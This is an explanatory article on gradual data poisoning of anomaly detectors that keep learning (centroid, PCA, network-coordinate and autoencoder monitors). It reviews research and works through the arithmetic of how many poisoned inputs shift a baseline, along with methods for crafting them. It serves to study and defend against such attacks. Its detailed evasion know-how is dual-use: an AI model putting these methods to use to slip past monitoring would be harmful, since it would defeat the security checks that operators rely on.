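# How repeated unusual inputs poison neural networks that keep learning

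## How a model learns what is normal, and why it keeps learning

Data poisoning means giving a machine-learning model data to learn from in order to change its later behavior. Many models learn only once, before release, so an attacker has to get at their training data in advance. Others keep learning from the data they process in use. For example, a company's network monitor may update its description of normal traffic every hour, which gives anyone who can send traffic across the network some influence over what counts as normal. If an attacker repeats an unusual input often enough, or works up to it in small enough steps, it may stop raising an alarm.

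### Learning from examples

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights hold everything the network has learned. Training means feeding the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

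A simple neuron with one input multiplies that input by a weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the neuron returns 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. A training step that moves the weight downhill by 0.05 times that slope raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The same input now gives 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes this slope for every weight in a large network, and training repeats the step over many examples. An example that appears many times affects the weights many times, regardless of who supplied it or why.

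### From a baseline to an alert

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal data look like and raises an alert when data deviate too far. It needs no examples of what it is supposed to catch. This is useful because, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out, normal behaviour is often well defined while attacks differ from case to case. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, instead used labelled examples of misconduct to train its market-manipulation surveillance. In FINRA's podcast episode *Deep Learning* (2022), its developer C.K. Chow named the scarcity of labels as a limiting factor. An anomaly detector doesn't need those labels, but it learns to treat whatever is in its training data as normal.

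The simplest such detector, analysed in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), needs no neural network. It treats each observation as a point in space and uses the average of its training points as the centre, c. The score of a new point x is its distance from c, and the detector raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold r. Suppose a monitor records only the length of requests to a web server, with an average of 200 characters and a threshold of 50. A request of 230 characters scores 30 and passes, while one of 400 scores 200 and raises an alert.

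The detector's baseline is its current learned description of normal data, and its acceptance region is the set of inputs it passes without an alert. Here, that region is a ball of radius r around c. The choice of r is a compromise, since a small radius produces more alerts than the analysts can handle and a large one lets misconduct through.

Real data seldom form a neat ball, so a detector may use a neural network such as an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal inputs well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies detectors of this kind for the computers that run pumps, valves and engines. At each moment the detector takes the largest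 gap between any sensor reading and its reconstruction. It raises an alert only if that gap exceeds the threshold at every moment in a short window, so a single spike does not set it off. But a longer window also lets a real attack run for longer before the detector raises an alert. An autoencoder has an acceptance region too, but its boundary is implicit in the network's weights rather than given by a centre and a radius.

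### Why the baseline has to move

A baseline describes past data, so it becomes outdated as the data changes. This change is called concept drift, whatever its cause. Kloft and Laskov note that the profile of traffic on a computer network depends strongly on the time of day, and that the calls programs make to the operating system depend on which applications are running. A monitor trained on one night's traffic would misclassify traffic the following morning.

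Physical plants also drift, even though the laws of physics that govern them do not change. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on an industrial boiler, where irregular fuel feeding changed the signals enough that engineers retrained the model that predicts mass flow. They also cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which drift had made the detector built on the older data useless.

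What counts as normal is even less stable in financial markets. *Deep incremental learning models for financial temporal tabular datasets with distribution shifts* (2023) argues that a change of market regime can make patterns learned from past prices obsolete or wrong. Its example is the combined prediction model of Numerai, a hedge fund that pools forecasts from outside contributors. In the first half of 2023, the model's loss from its peak was about four times bigger than in its earlier history. The paper sorted periods into good and bad regimes afterward, based on the model's own performance, so the case suggests drift but doesn't prove it. Regulators still expect firms to keep up with changes. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) faults brokerage firms for failing to re-examine their surveillance thresholds as their business, their customers or the market change.

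### How updates happen

Online adaptation updates a model in use from the data it is processing, after each item or at short intervals. For the centre-and-radius detector this takes one line of arithmetic. If the detector keeps everything it has ever received, the nth item x changes the centre to

c′ = (1 − 1/n) c + x/n

Because n keeps growing, each new item counts for less than the one before, and the detector becomes steadily harder to move. Kloft and Laskov object that this limits its response to legitimate changes in the data as much as to an attacker's inputs.

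A sliding window holds n fixed. Each new item pushes out an old one, xᵢ, and the centre becomes

c′ = c + (x − xᵢ)/n

The detector can remove the oldest item, a random one, or the new item's nearest neighbour. A fourth rule subtracts the centre itself instead of a stored item, so the detector doesn't need to store past data. Because n is fixed, new items have the same influence on the centre however long the detector has been running. The baseline can therefore adapt to real change, but an attacker can also shift it.

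Periodic retraining is the more natural arrangement for deep networks, because a round of training takes far more computation than one line of arithmetic. The operator collects data for a while, then retrains the model with the new data included. Retraining need not follow a fixed schedule. *Online Detection of Changes in Moment-Based Projections* (2023) proposes a statistical monitor that tracks a network's predictions and signals a need for retraining only when the data have changed in a way that affects them. At FINRA, analysts review what the surveillance models flag, discuss changes with the data scientists, and add or remove training examples by hand. Susan Tibbs, who headed the programme, said in FINRA's 2022 episode that she did not expect the process ever to become automatic. A trader can still add trades to the data such a system examines, but has no direct way to label them.

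Continual learning is a related idea, but it aims to train one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets without losing what the model learned before.

Operators can also filter what the model learns from. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the model retrains only on data that raised no alert. This stops the crudest attack, in which someone floods the system with input it should reject. But it also means that the current baseline determines which data shapes the next one. An attacker can exploit this by sending inputs just inside the acceptance region, waiting for the region to shift, and then going a little further. The literature often calls this gradual poisoning a boiling-frog attack.

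### Poisoning, evasion, backdoors and drift

An attacker can get a malicious request past a web server's monitor in two ways. One is evasion, which means rewriting the request to resemble ordinary traffic so that the model misclassifies it. This leaves the model unchanged. Data poisoning changes the model instead. The attacker sends odd but acceptable requests until the model's baseline has moved far enough to include the malicious request, which can then be sent unaltered.

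Evasion is usually quicker than poisoning, but making an attack look normal can also make it ineffective. Suppose an intruder wants a water tank to overflow and so makes its sensor report a low level while the tank is full. The false reading has to be badly wrong to do any damage, and the detector is designed to notice badly wrong readings. An intruder who controls only a few sensors may find it very hard to cause physical harm while still looking normal, which Kravchik and colleagues give as a reason to expect poisoning in industrial plants.

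A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. In the best-known early case, from 2017, researchers stamped a small patch on some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels to a class the researchers had chosen. The classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later test inputs, because the attacker must present the trigger again to set off the backdoor. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but a backdoor differs from a shifted baseline, which has no trigger and will pass any sufficiently similar input from anyone.

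Accidental drift can move a baseline in the same way as poisoning, for example when customers change their habits or a pump wears out. Poisoning is deliberate, but the data may not show whether a change was intended. *Learning under Concept Drift* describes adversaries' actions as the primary source of drift in intrusion detection, ahead of changes in technology and normal use.

Security researchers also sort attacks by the harm they do. An attack on integrity makes the model give the wrong answer the attacker wants, typically by letting a harmful input pass. An attack on availability makes the model useless, either by making it fail generally or by causing so many false alarms that the operator switches it off. Kloft and Laskov call the false-alarm tactic a "red herring" attack and class their own poisoning attack as an integrity attack.

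Vassilev and colleagues classify the attacks on the centre-and-radius detector and on plant detectors as availability attacks, but both seem to fit their definition of integrity attacks better. In each case, the attacker wants one particular input to pass and everything else to keep working. Kravchik and colleagues constrain their attack so that the poisoned detector raises no false alarms on normal data. False alarms would draw attention to the detector while the attacker still needs it to keep learning.

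### What the attacker can do and know

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) ranks attackers on the training process by their access. Attackers with the least access can only add new data, which is called data injection. Those with more access can modify the stored training data, and those with the most can tamper with the learning algorithm.

Most work on poisoned baselines assumes the attacker holds the weakest of these positions. Kloft and Laskov describe this attacker as having "append" permission but not "write" permission. This assumption fits a web server that has secure files but must accept requests from strangers, or an exchange where traders can place orders but cannot change earlier ones. Kravchik and colleagues assume a slightly different attacker, who falsifies a plant's readings at the sensor, before they are recorded, but cannot reach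 the protected network that holds the detector and its stored data.

Attackers who can only add data differ in how much they add. The attacker's share, ν, is the fraction of incoming data that the attacker supplies, and a limit on ν is one of the main constraints that researchers put on an attack.

The usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge is far more generous. Kloft and Laskov appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. They also assume the attacker knows the current baseline precisely, arguing that someone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can train a close copy. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none. They concede that white-box assumptions are very strong, but researchers make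 them to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker can do without some of that knowledge. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the retraining schedule can estimate the longest likely gap between rounds and space the poisoned inputs further apart than that. Other knowledge is harder to get. Someone watching a network may be able to work out roughly what its monitor has learned, but a trader sees little of what a broker's surveillance model takes in. An attack that succeeds with full knowledge could take an outsider much longer or lead to the outsider being detected.

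FINRA describes groups of nominee accounts, funded and controlled by the same people, that coordinate sales of their shares to prepare a price manipulation. Suppose a broker uses a surveillance model to detect such sales and updates the model's baseline from each day's trading. The people behind the accounts could make small coordinated sales every day, each close enough to normal to pass, until a sale that would have raised an alert at the start no longer does.

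## How repetition moves a running average

How many inputs such an attack takes depends on how the detector learns. For the centre-and-radius detector, a little arithmetic gives the number.

In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyse, the detector updates its centre c only with points it accepts, and its radius r stays fixed. They justify the fixed radius by arguing that analysts usually set this threshold by hand after inspecting alarms, and that a detector that also learned its radius would give attackers a second parameter to poison.

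Suppose an attacker wants to get a 400-character request past the web server's monitor from the earlier example, which has an average of 200 characters and a threshold of 50. The request passes once the average is within 50 characters of it, so the attacker has to raise the average from 200 to 350. Displacement is the distance poisoning has moved the centre of the baseline, divided by the radius of the acceptance region. Here the radius is the threshold of 50, so the displacement has to reach 150/50 = 3.

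When the data have several dimensions, only movement towards the target counts. If a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the original centre c₀ to the target, the displacement after i attack points is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

The dot product picks out the part of the centre's movement that lies along a.

### Poisoning from the edge

A new point x pulls the centre towards itself by a fraction of the gap between them, and that fraction is 1/n if the average covers n points. The attacker wants the gap to be as wide as possible, but the detector rejects any point more than r away. The best choice is therefore a point exactly on the edge of the acceptance region, on the side facing the target:

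x = c + r a

A point placed one radius from the centre, in the direction the attacker wants, moves the centre by 1/n of a radius. A point further out has no effect, and a point closer in or off to one side moves the centre less in that direction.

If n is 1,000, the first poisoned request is 250 characters long and raises the average from 200 to 200.05. This moves the edge too, so the next request can be 250.05 characters long. An attacker who kept sending the same 250-character request could move the average no further than 250, a displacement of 1. To move it further, the attacker has to lengthen the requests as the edge moves.

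### What forgetting costs

A detector with unlimited memory averages everything it has ever accepted. If it starts with n honest points, the first attack point has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on. The displacement after i points is the sum of these weights, which is never more than a logarithm:

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the least number of points the attacker needs:

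i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

The effort grows exponentially with the distance. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later proved it another way.

With a fixed window, n never grows. Under the simplest rule, in which the detector subtracts the current centre to make room for the new point, every attack point moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius. The displacement is then

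Dᵢ = i/n

and the attacker needs only nD points. For n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows.

| Displacement needed | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The attacker with the 400-character request needs about 19,100 poisoned requests against a detector with unlimited memory and 3,000 against one with a fixed window. With unlimited memory, the original 1,000 honest requests stay in the average, and so do the attacker's own early requests, which were only slightly too long and now also keep the average low. By the end, each new request has a weight of about 1 in 20,000. With a fixed window, the weight stays at 1 in 1,000 because the detector discards an old request for each new one it adds.

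The detector can only follow legitimate changes if old requests lose their influence, so Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. A window of 10,000 would raise the number of requests an attacker needs from 3,000 to 30,000, but the detector would also take ten times as many requests to adapt when customers start sending longer ones.

The table also shows that when the target is close, the amount of past data the average keeps makes little difference. At a displacement of 0.1, the attacker needs only five extra points if the average keeps all past data.

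### Which old point to drop

The formula i/n is exact when the detector subtracts its own centre. Kloft and Laskov show that it also holds on average when the detector removes a random stored point instead, because the centre is the average of the stored points.

Removing the oldest point is a little worse for the defender. The first points removed are honest ones, which lie around the original centre. Because the attacker is moving the current centre away from them, removing them shifts it further in the same direction. By the same arithmetic as before, the first n attack points then move the centre by about 1.7 instead of 1.

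Removing the new point's nearest neighbour keeps the stored data varied. It also means that repeating an input barely moves the centre, because each copy only replaces the previous one. Kloft and Laskov had expected this rule to be harder to attack, but they found that an attacker can still beat it by choosing which stored point to replace.

The attacker divides the space into cells, each made up of the locations nearest to one stored point. In each cell, the attacker finds the location furthest towards the target that is still inside the acceptance region, then picks the cell where the new point would land furthest ahead of the stored point it replaces. As the acceptance region moves, some cells fall entirely outside it. The stored points in those cells become permanent, because the detector will never accept anything near enough to replace them, and they hold the centre back. The attacker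 therefore has to use a move to replace each one before its cell leaves the region.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on artificial data. They drew 100 starting points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the radius so that the detector would reject about one honest point in a thousand, and let the attacker insert 500 points. They averaged the results over ten runs. The displacement always grew linearly, and its slope rose with the number of dimensions until there were more dimensions than stored points. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but with many it was faster than against the rule that subtracts the centre, because the cells are larger and leave more room to place a point well ahead of its neighbour.

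That is bad news for practical detectors, which usually describe each input with many numbers.

### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

All these figures apply only when every new point comes from the attacker. On a working server, legitimate requests keep arriving and pull the centre back.

If the attacker's share is ν, the next point is an attack with probability ν and pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. With probability 1 − ν it is honest. Suppose that the detector accepts every honest point, and that honest points are still centred where they were at the start. On average, an honest point then lies D radii behind the displaced centre and pulls it back by D/n. The expected change from one incoming point is

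(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

The push stays the same, while the pull grows with the distance. They balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack goes on. After i incoming points of both kinds, it is

E(Dᵢ) = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ) · ν/(1 − ν)

The ceiling is 0.053 radii at a share of 5%, 0.25 at 20% and 1 at 50%. If n is 1,000 and the share is 5%, the centre covers about 94% of the distance to its ceiling within 3,000 incoming points, so most of the damage comes early.

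The quantity ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of attack points per honest point. To move the centre by a fifth of a radius, an attacker has to keep sending one point for every five honest ones. That is 200,000 poisoned requests a day on a site with a million honest ones, but only 20 on a site with a hundred. A detector that is quite safe on a busy server may therefore be easy to poison on a quiet one.

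Kloft and Laskov regard the ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than Nelson and Joseph's result that an attack needs exponentially many points, because an attacker with unlimited patience could still supply them. They simulated an attacker who controlled 5% of the incoming points, using a window of 100,000 points and honest data spread evenly over a circle. Over 500,000 points, the average displacement across ten runs stayed close to the formula's prediction.

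But the ceiling limits only the average shift, and the actual shift can vary more when the window is smaller. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 5%, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. An attacker who can watch the baseline could wait until chance has moved it in a useful direction before sending the real attack.

### When the detector rejects honest data

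The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point cannot hold for long. As the acceptance region moves towards the target, honest points on the opposite side fall outside it. The detector rejects these points and doesn't learn from them, even though they would have pulled the centre back the most.

Suppose honest requests are spread evenly from 150 to 250 characters. When the average reaches 250, the monitor accepts lengths from 200 to 300, so it learns from only half of the honest requests. These are on average 25 characters shorter than the centre, or half a radius. Averaged over all honest requests, including the rejected ones, the pull is therefore a quarter of an attack point's push, which is the strongest it gets. If the average reaches 300, the monitor rejects every honest request and learns only from the attacker.

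In this example, an attacker who sends more than one request for every four honest ones, or just over 20% of the total, can move the average as far as they like. The ceiling formula implies that moving it by 3 would require a 75% share. The formula is wrong here because it assumes a pull from honest requests that the detector has removed.

Rejected honest points leave evidence, since each one is a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the fraction of honest points that the detector may reject at α. If the fraction exceeds α, the operator restores a safe earlier baseline.

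The cap limits the damage in a way that a short calculation makes clear. Honest points lie within one radius of the original centre, so losing a fraction α of them can shift the average position of the rest by only so much: it adds at most α to the forward push per honest point. The honest points that remain, at least a fraction 1 − α, still pull back in proportion to D. The expected change per incoming point is now at most

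(ν + α(1 − ν) − (1 − ν)(1 − α)D) / n

and setting this to zero gives the new ceiling:

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The full proof also requires honest data to be symmetric along the attack direction, so that restoring the old baseline doesn't itself help the attacker. With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, the ceiling is 0.058, slightly above the 0.053 for a detector that rejects no honest data. With α at 10%, it is 0.17. A strict cap keeps the ceiling close to ν/(1 − ν) but can't bring it below that, so an attacker with a large enough share can still succeed.

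How strict the cap can be depends on how many honest points lie near the edge. If lengths are spread evenly from 150 to 250 characters, shifting the average by half a character makes the monitor reject 0.5% of honest requests. Ordinary fluctuation could cause that shift without an attacker. Kloft and Laskov warn that too low a cap would stop learning almost permanently, while too high a cap would let an attack through. The operator also needs enough data to estimate the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only after checking that rate.

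### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 requests sampled from the 145,069 that a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany received over ten days. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. Kloft and Laskov described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This gives more than 16 million possible dimensions, but about 250 combinations of them captured 99% of the variation in normal traffic.

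The researchers first tested an attacker who controlled all the incoming data. The detector stored 250 requests and replaced the nearest one each time it accepted a new request. To get the exploits accepted, the attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n, partly because the theory lets an attacker place a point anywhere, but many points in this space don't correspond to any possible string of bytes. The researchers had to approximate the ideal points by splicing together pieces of ordinary requests. Some of these spliced requests could be long enough to attract attention. An attacker could hide the extra bytes in a part of the request that the server ignores.

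Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who controls a limited share of traffic. They measured how far each exploit lay outside the acceptance region and calculated the share the attacker would need for the region to reach it. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, and the shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated attacks with the nearest and the furthest exploit against the rule that subtracts the centre.

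| Exploit | Distance outside the region, in radii | Predicted share needed | Failed at | Succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were fairly accurate given how much the theory assumes about honest data. This may be partly because the distances were short. All 20 exploits started within a fifth of a radius of being accepted, so the attacker never had to push the detector far enough for it to start rejecting large amounts of honest traffic. At such distances, unlimited memory would have done little to protect the detector. An attacker with full control would need about 179 points to reach the furthest exploit against a window of 1,000, and about 196 if the detector kept all its data.

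The test covered one server and a small sample of its traffic, so the shares won't carry over to other systems. But the gap between normal data and the attack matters in them too. A detector that barely distinguishes the two is easy to poison, whatever its update rule.

### Moving a direction instead of a centre

Many network monitors instead describe normal data using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of measurements varies most. On a large network, traffic on many links rises and falls together over the day, so a handful of directions can describe most of the normal variation. The detector subtracts the part of the traffic that lies along those directions and raises an alert if the remainder is too large.

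Suppose a detector monitors two links whose traffic varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 units on link A and 2 on link B. If the detector models normal variation along only one direction, training selects A because its variance is larger, and a surge of 20 units on B counts entirely as abnormal. But if an attacker adds junk traffic to B before the surge, in random amounts with a standard deviation of 11, the variance on B rises from 4 to 125. This exceeds the variance of 100 on A, so the next round of training selects B instead, and the detector treats the same surge as normal variation.

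The attacker's junk traffic varied so much that the detector has learned to treat large swings on B as normal, even though a surge still doesn't look average. In this toy case, the attack has the obvious side effect that ordinary swings on A would now count as unexplained. Real detectors monitor many links and keep several directions.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the poisoning of PCA detectors and developed a defence. A related paper from the same year, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, compares short and long attacks on detectors for backbone networks, the main links that carry traffic between regions. An attacker in a hurry has to inject a lot of junk traffic, which the paper calls chaff. In the paper's boiling-frog attack, the attacker spreads the poisoning over a longer period. This greatly reduced the volume of chaff and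 lengthened the attack only moderately, which suits an attacker who is more worried about being noticed than about losing time. Even small attacks undermined an otherwise successful detector.

### Poisoning a map of the internet

In 2009, researchers tried gradual poisoning on a running network. They targeted a network coordinate system, which gives each computer a position on an imaginary map so that the distance between two computers on the map predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. File-sharing programs have used such maps to find nearby computers without measuring the delay to every one.

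In Vivaldi, a widely used design, each computer regularly asks some others for their positions and measures the delay to them. It moves its own position closer to another computer if the map puts them too far apart, and farther away if the map puts them too close together. A malicious computer can disrupt this by reporting false positions. Other researchers had therefore added a filter that rejects reports too far from earlier ones. The filter measures distance relative to past variation in each direction, so its acceptance region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Like the centre-and-radius detector, it leaves rejected reports out of its history.

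In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues got past the filter by changing a false position in small steps. Each time a victim asked for a position, the attacking computer reported one slightly further along a path to a distant point on the map. They tested this on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, using an existing implementation of Vivaldi to which they had added the filter. The attackers joined after two hours, once the map had settled. The researchers measured the damage by the median relative error, the typical gap between predicted and actual delay as a fraction of the actual delay.

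With no attackers, the error was about 0.12. When 11% of the computers attacked in steps of 2 milliseconds, it reached 0.25 at 500 minutes. The researchers also ran a crude attack on the unfiltered system, in which 11% of computers reported random positions, and the error after the same time was 0.23. The gradual attack did as much damage with the filter as the random attack did without it. It also kept getting worse, and after 1,000 minutes the error exceeded 0.5 even with only 5% of computers attacking. The random attack's error never exceeded 0.23 at any reported time.

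Even steps of 1 or 2 milliseconds began to have an effect about four hours after the attackers joined, and steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds did so after about two. In another version of the attack, 6% of the computers pulled the rest towards two opposite points, splitting the map into two groups that drifted apart. In a third, attackers making up 11% of the network posed as close neighbours, and in a snapshot at 500 minutes an attacker was a victim's nearest computer 41% of the time. On a file-sharing network, that could make the attacker the first computer a victim contacts for a file.

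Chan-Tin and colleagues tested one filter at one setting. They expected the same attack to defeat another filter, which predicts each computer's next position from its earlier path, but left that test for later work. A tighter threshold might have slowed the attack, but they note that it would also make the map less accurate by rejecting good reports.

An attacker with 5% of the data would hardly move the centre-and-radius detector if honest points kept pulling it back to where it started. This limit depends on the honest data not changing. Honest computers in Vivaldi also pull victims back, and they kept them from reaching the attackers' chosen point. But poisoning can change the honest data there, because honest computers work out their positions from one another. Once a victim has moved, it truthfully reports its wrong position to others, and any that accept the report move as well. Those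 whose filters reject it cut the victim off, which is what the attacker wanted.

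## Whether neural networks can be shifted in the same way

When the centre-and-radius detector accepts a point, only its centre moves, and by a known amount. A neural network keeps its baseline in weights that it uses for every input, so learning from one odd input also changes how it treats others. This can help an attacker, because similar inputs may start to pass as well, but it can also hinder the attack, because normal inputs may start to raise alerts.

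A single neuron is enough to show both effects. Suppose two meters measure the flow through the same pipe, and a detector predicts the second reading by multiplying the first by a weight. The flow is normally between 1 and 2 units, the meters agree, and the weight is 1. The detector raises an alert if the second reading differs from the prediction by more than 0.2.

An attacker who controls the second meter wants it to read 1.4 when the true flow is 1. Reporting 1.4 immediately would raise an alert, so the attacker starts with 1.2, which passes. One training step of the size used earlier raises the weight from 1 to 1.02. This raises the prediction for a flow of 1 to 1.02, but it also raises the prediction for a flow of 2 to 2.04, although the attacker sent no false readings at that flow.

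The weight has to reach 1.2 before the detector accepts a reading of 1.4. But once the weight passes 1.1, the prediction is above 2.2 when the correct reading is 2, and the detector raises an alert. So an attacker who wants to avoid false alarms can't get the detector to accept a reading above 1.3 at a flow of 1.

A slightly larger detector that also learns a constant to add to its output can let the reading of 1.4 through and still accept every normal reading, with a weight of 0.9 and a constant of 0.3. A deep network has many more adjustable numbers, so it may be able to learn an exception for the attack while treating normal data much as before. It is harder to say whether training would produce that exception.

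The attacker's share of the readings also predicts the outcome less well than it does for a running average. Suppose the one-weight detector trains on equal numbers of false readings of 1.2 at a flow of 1 and honest readings at a flow of 2, until its error stops falling. The weight settles at 1.04, well below the midpoint of 1.1, because the error changes faster with the weight at larger flows, so the honest readings count for more.

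### Why order matters

The order of the readings also matters. If the detector takes one training step on the false reading and then one on a true reading at a flow of 2, the weight ends at 1.012. In the opposite order it ends at 1.02, because the true reading matches the initial prediction and doesn't change the weight.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, built attacks around this and tested them on linear classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks but learn by the same kind of gradient step, one example at a time. Their attacker knew the whole stream of training data in advance and could alter a limited number of examples, keeping the altered values within a fixed range.

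They compared three ways of choosing which examples to alter. One repeatedly picks the example with the most influence on the result. Another searches for the best unbroken run of examples to alter. The third alters a block at the start of the stream to teach the model something wrong, then alters examples at regular intervals to keep it from recovering. This last method suits an attacker who wants the model to be wrong throughout, because an unbroken run mostly harms the versions of the model that come soon after it.

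Attackers who considered the order of the training examples did much more damage than those who ignored it. Models whose training steps shrank quickly were more vulnerable, probably because clean examples that arrived late could no longer undo early poisoning. A running average with unlimited memory also becomes hard to shift after many inputs, but this protects it much less against an attacker who is present from the start.

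Few real attackers would know the whole stream in advance, and *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) does not assume that they do. Its attacker alters each item as it arrives, without knowing what will come next or how the data are distributed. The paper treats the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle with constant small corrections, and the resulting attacks were near-optimal in experiments. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) also studied a weaker, more realistic attacker, and found that success against a defended model depended on how easy the learning task was.

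### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Against a running average, the attacker's best point has a simple formula. Against a neural network, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Let T be the existing training data, P the poisoned data and A the attack that the model should later accept. The inner problem is the training itself:

w\*(P) = the weights that minimise the training error on T and P together

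The outer problem is the attacker's:

choose P to minimise the model's error on A, using the weights w\*(P)

An autoencoder raises no alert on A if its reconstruction error on A is low enough. In Kravchik and colleagues' attacks on industrial plants, the attacker must also avoid triggering alerts on the poisoned data and on normal data.

This is difficult because A never appears in the training data, so the attacker can affect the model's error on A only through the weights. To find out what a candidate P does to the weights, the attacker has to train the model again.

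*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) proposed two ways to search for P. The simpler one, interpolation, requires the attacker to know both the starting signal and the target. The attacker tries a signal partway between them. If that raises an alert, the attacker tries a smaller step. If not, the attacker adds the signal to the training data, retrains the model and continues from there, until the model accepts the target or the steps become too small to matter.

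The other method, back-gradient optimisation, calculates which change to the poisoned data would reduce the error on the target fastest. By the chain rule, this depends on how the poisoned data affect the final weights and how those weights affect the error. The first effect is hard to calculate because training changes the weights many times and doesn't keep the intermediate values. The method therefore runs training backwards, recovering the earlier weights and adding up the influence of the poisoned data at each step. With this extra computation, one round took about 67 seconds in the 2020 tests on overlapping sequences, compared with 1.2 seconds for interpolation.

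Both methods are harder to apply to industrial detectors, which usually process a signal in short overlapping sequences. Each reading appears in several sequences, so a false reading has to look plausible in all of them, and the attacker has to plan a stretch of poisoned signal much longer than the attack itself.

### First tests on autoencoders

*Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Valjic, 2018), the earliest of these tests on an autoencoder, used no such optimisation. It studied a network monitor that repeatedly retrained on data it had classified with high confidence, so any attack it misclassified as normal traffic went into its next training set. Madani and Valjic trained the autoencoder on 812,814 normal records from NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion-detection dataset, and compared it with a detector based on principal component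 analysis.

The autoencoder's ability to detect attacks stayed more stable as contamination built up. But the contamination consisted of existing attack records that were not designed to shift that particular network. The result therefore shows some resistance to careless retraining, and is much weaker evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who can calculate what to send.

Kravchik and Shabtai tested an attacker who knew the detector's weights, settings and retraining schedule. The detector was an autoencoder, and they first tested it on artificial waves with a threshold of 0.2. When it processed each wave as a whole, they could get it to accept distortions of up to 0.4. The amount of poisoned data needed rose almost in proportion to the size of the distortion, much as it does for a running average with a fixed window. It also rose with the amount of training data,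 and a distortion of 0.4 required more poisoned samples than there were training samples.

With short overlapping sequences, the attack's success depended on where in the wave it came. Neither method could get the detector to accept a significant rise at the peak, which would take the signal beyond its normal range. It was easier to get rises accepted at the lowest point or on the slope. This favours the defender, because an attacker who wants the plant's controls to react usually gains most from false readings beyond the normal range.

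Kravchik and Shabtai then used data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset records 51 sensor readings and equipment states every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. They selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings.

The autoencoder withstood all ten attacks at their original size. Many were extreme. In one, the false water level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest level in the training data was 1. When the researchers made the attacks smaller, four succeeded, but adding two related signals to the model stopped three of those. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made it impossible to poison the detector into accepting that attack.

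Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated". They suggested that physical laws relate the signals too closely for a false one to fit, and that a small network has too few weights to accept an attack without also changing how it responds to normal data. The two-meter detector has the same limitation on a smaller scale.

### A second study with the opposite result

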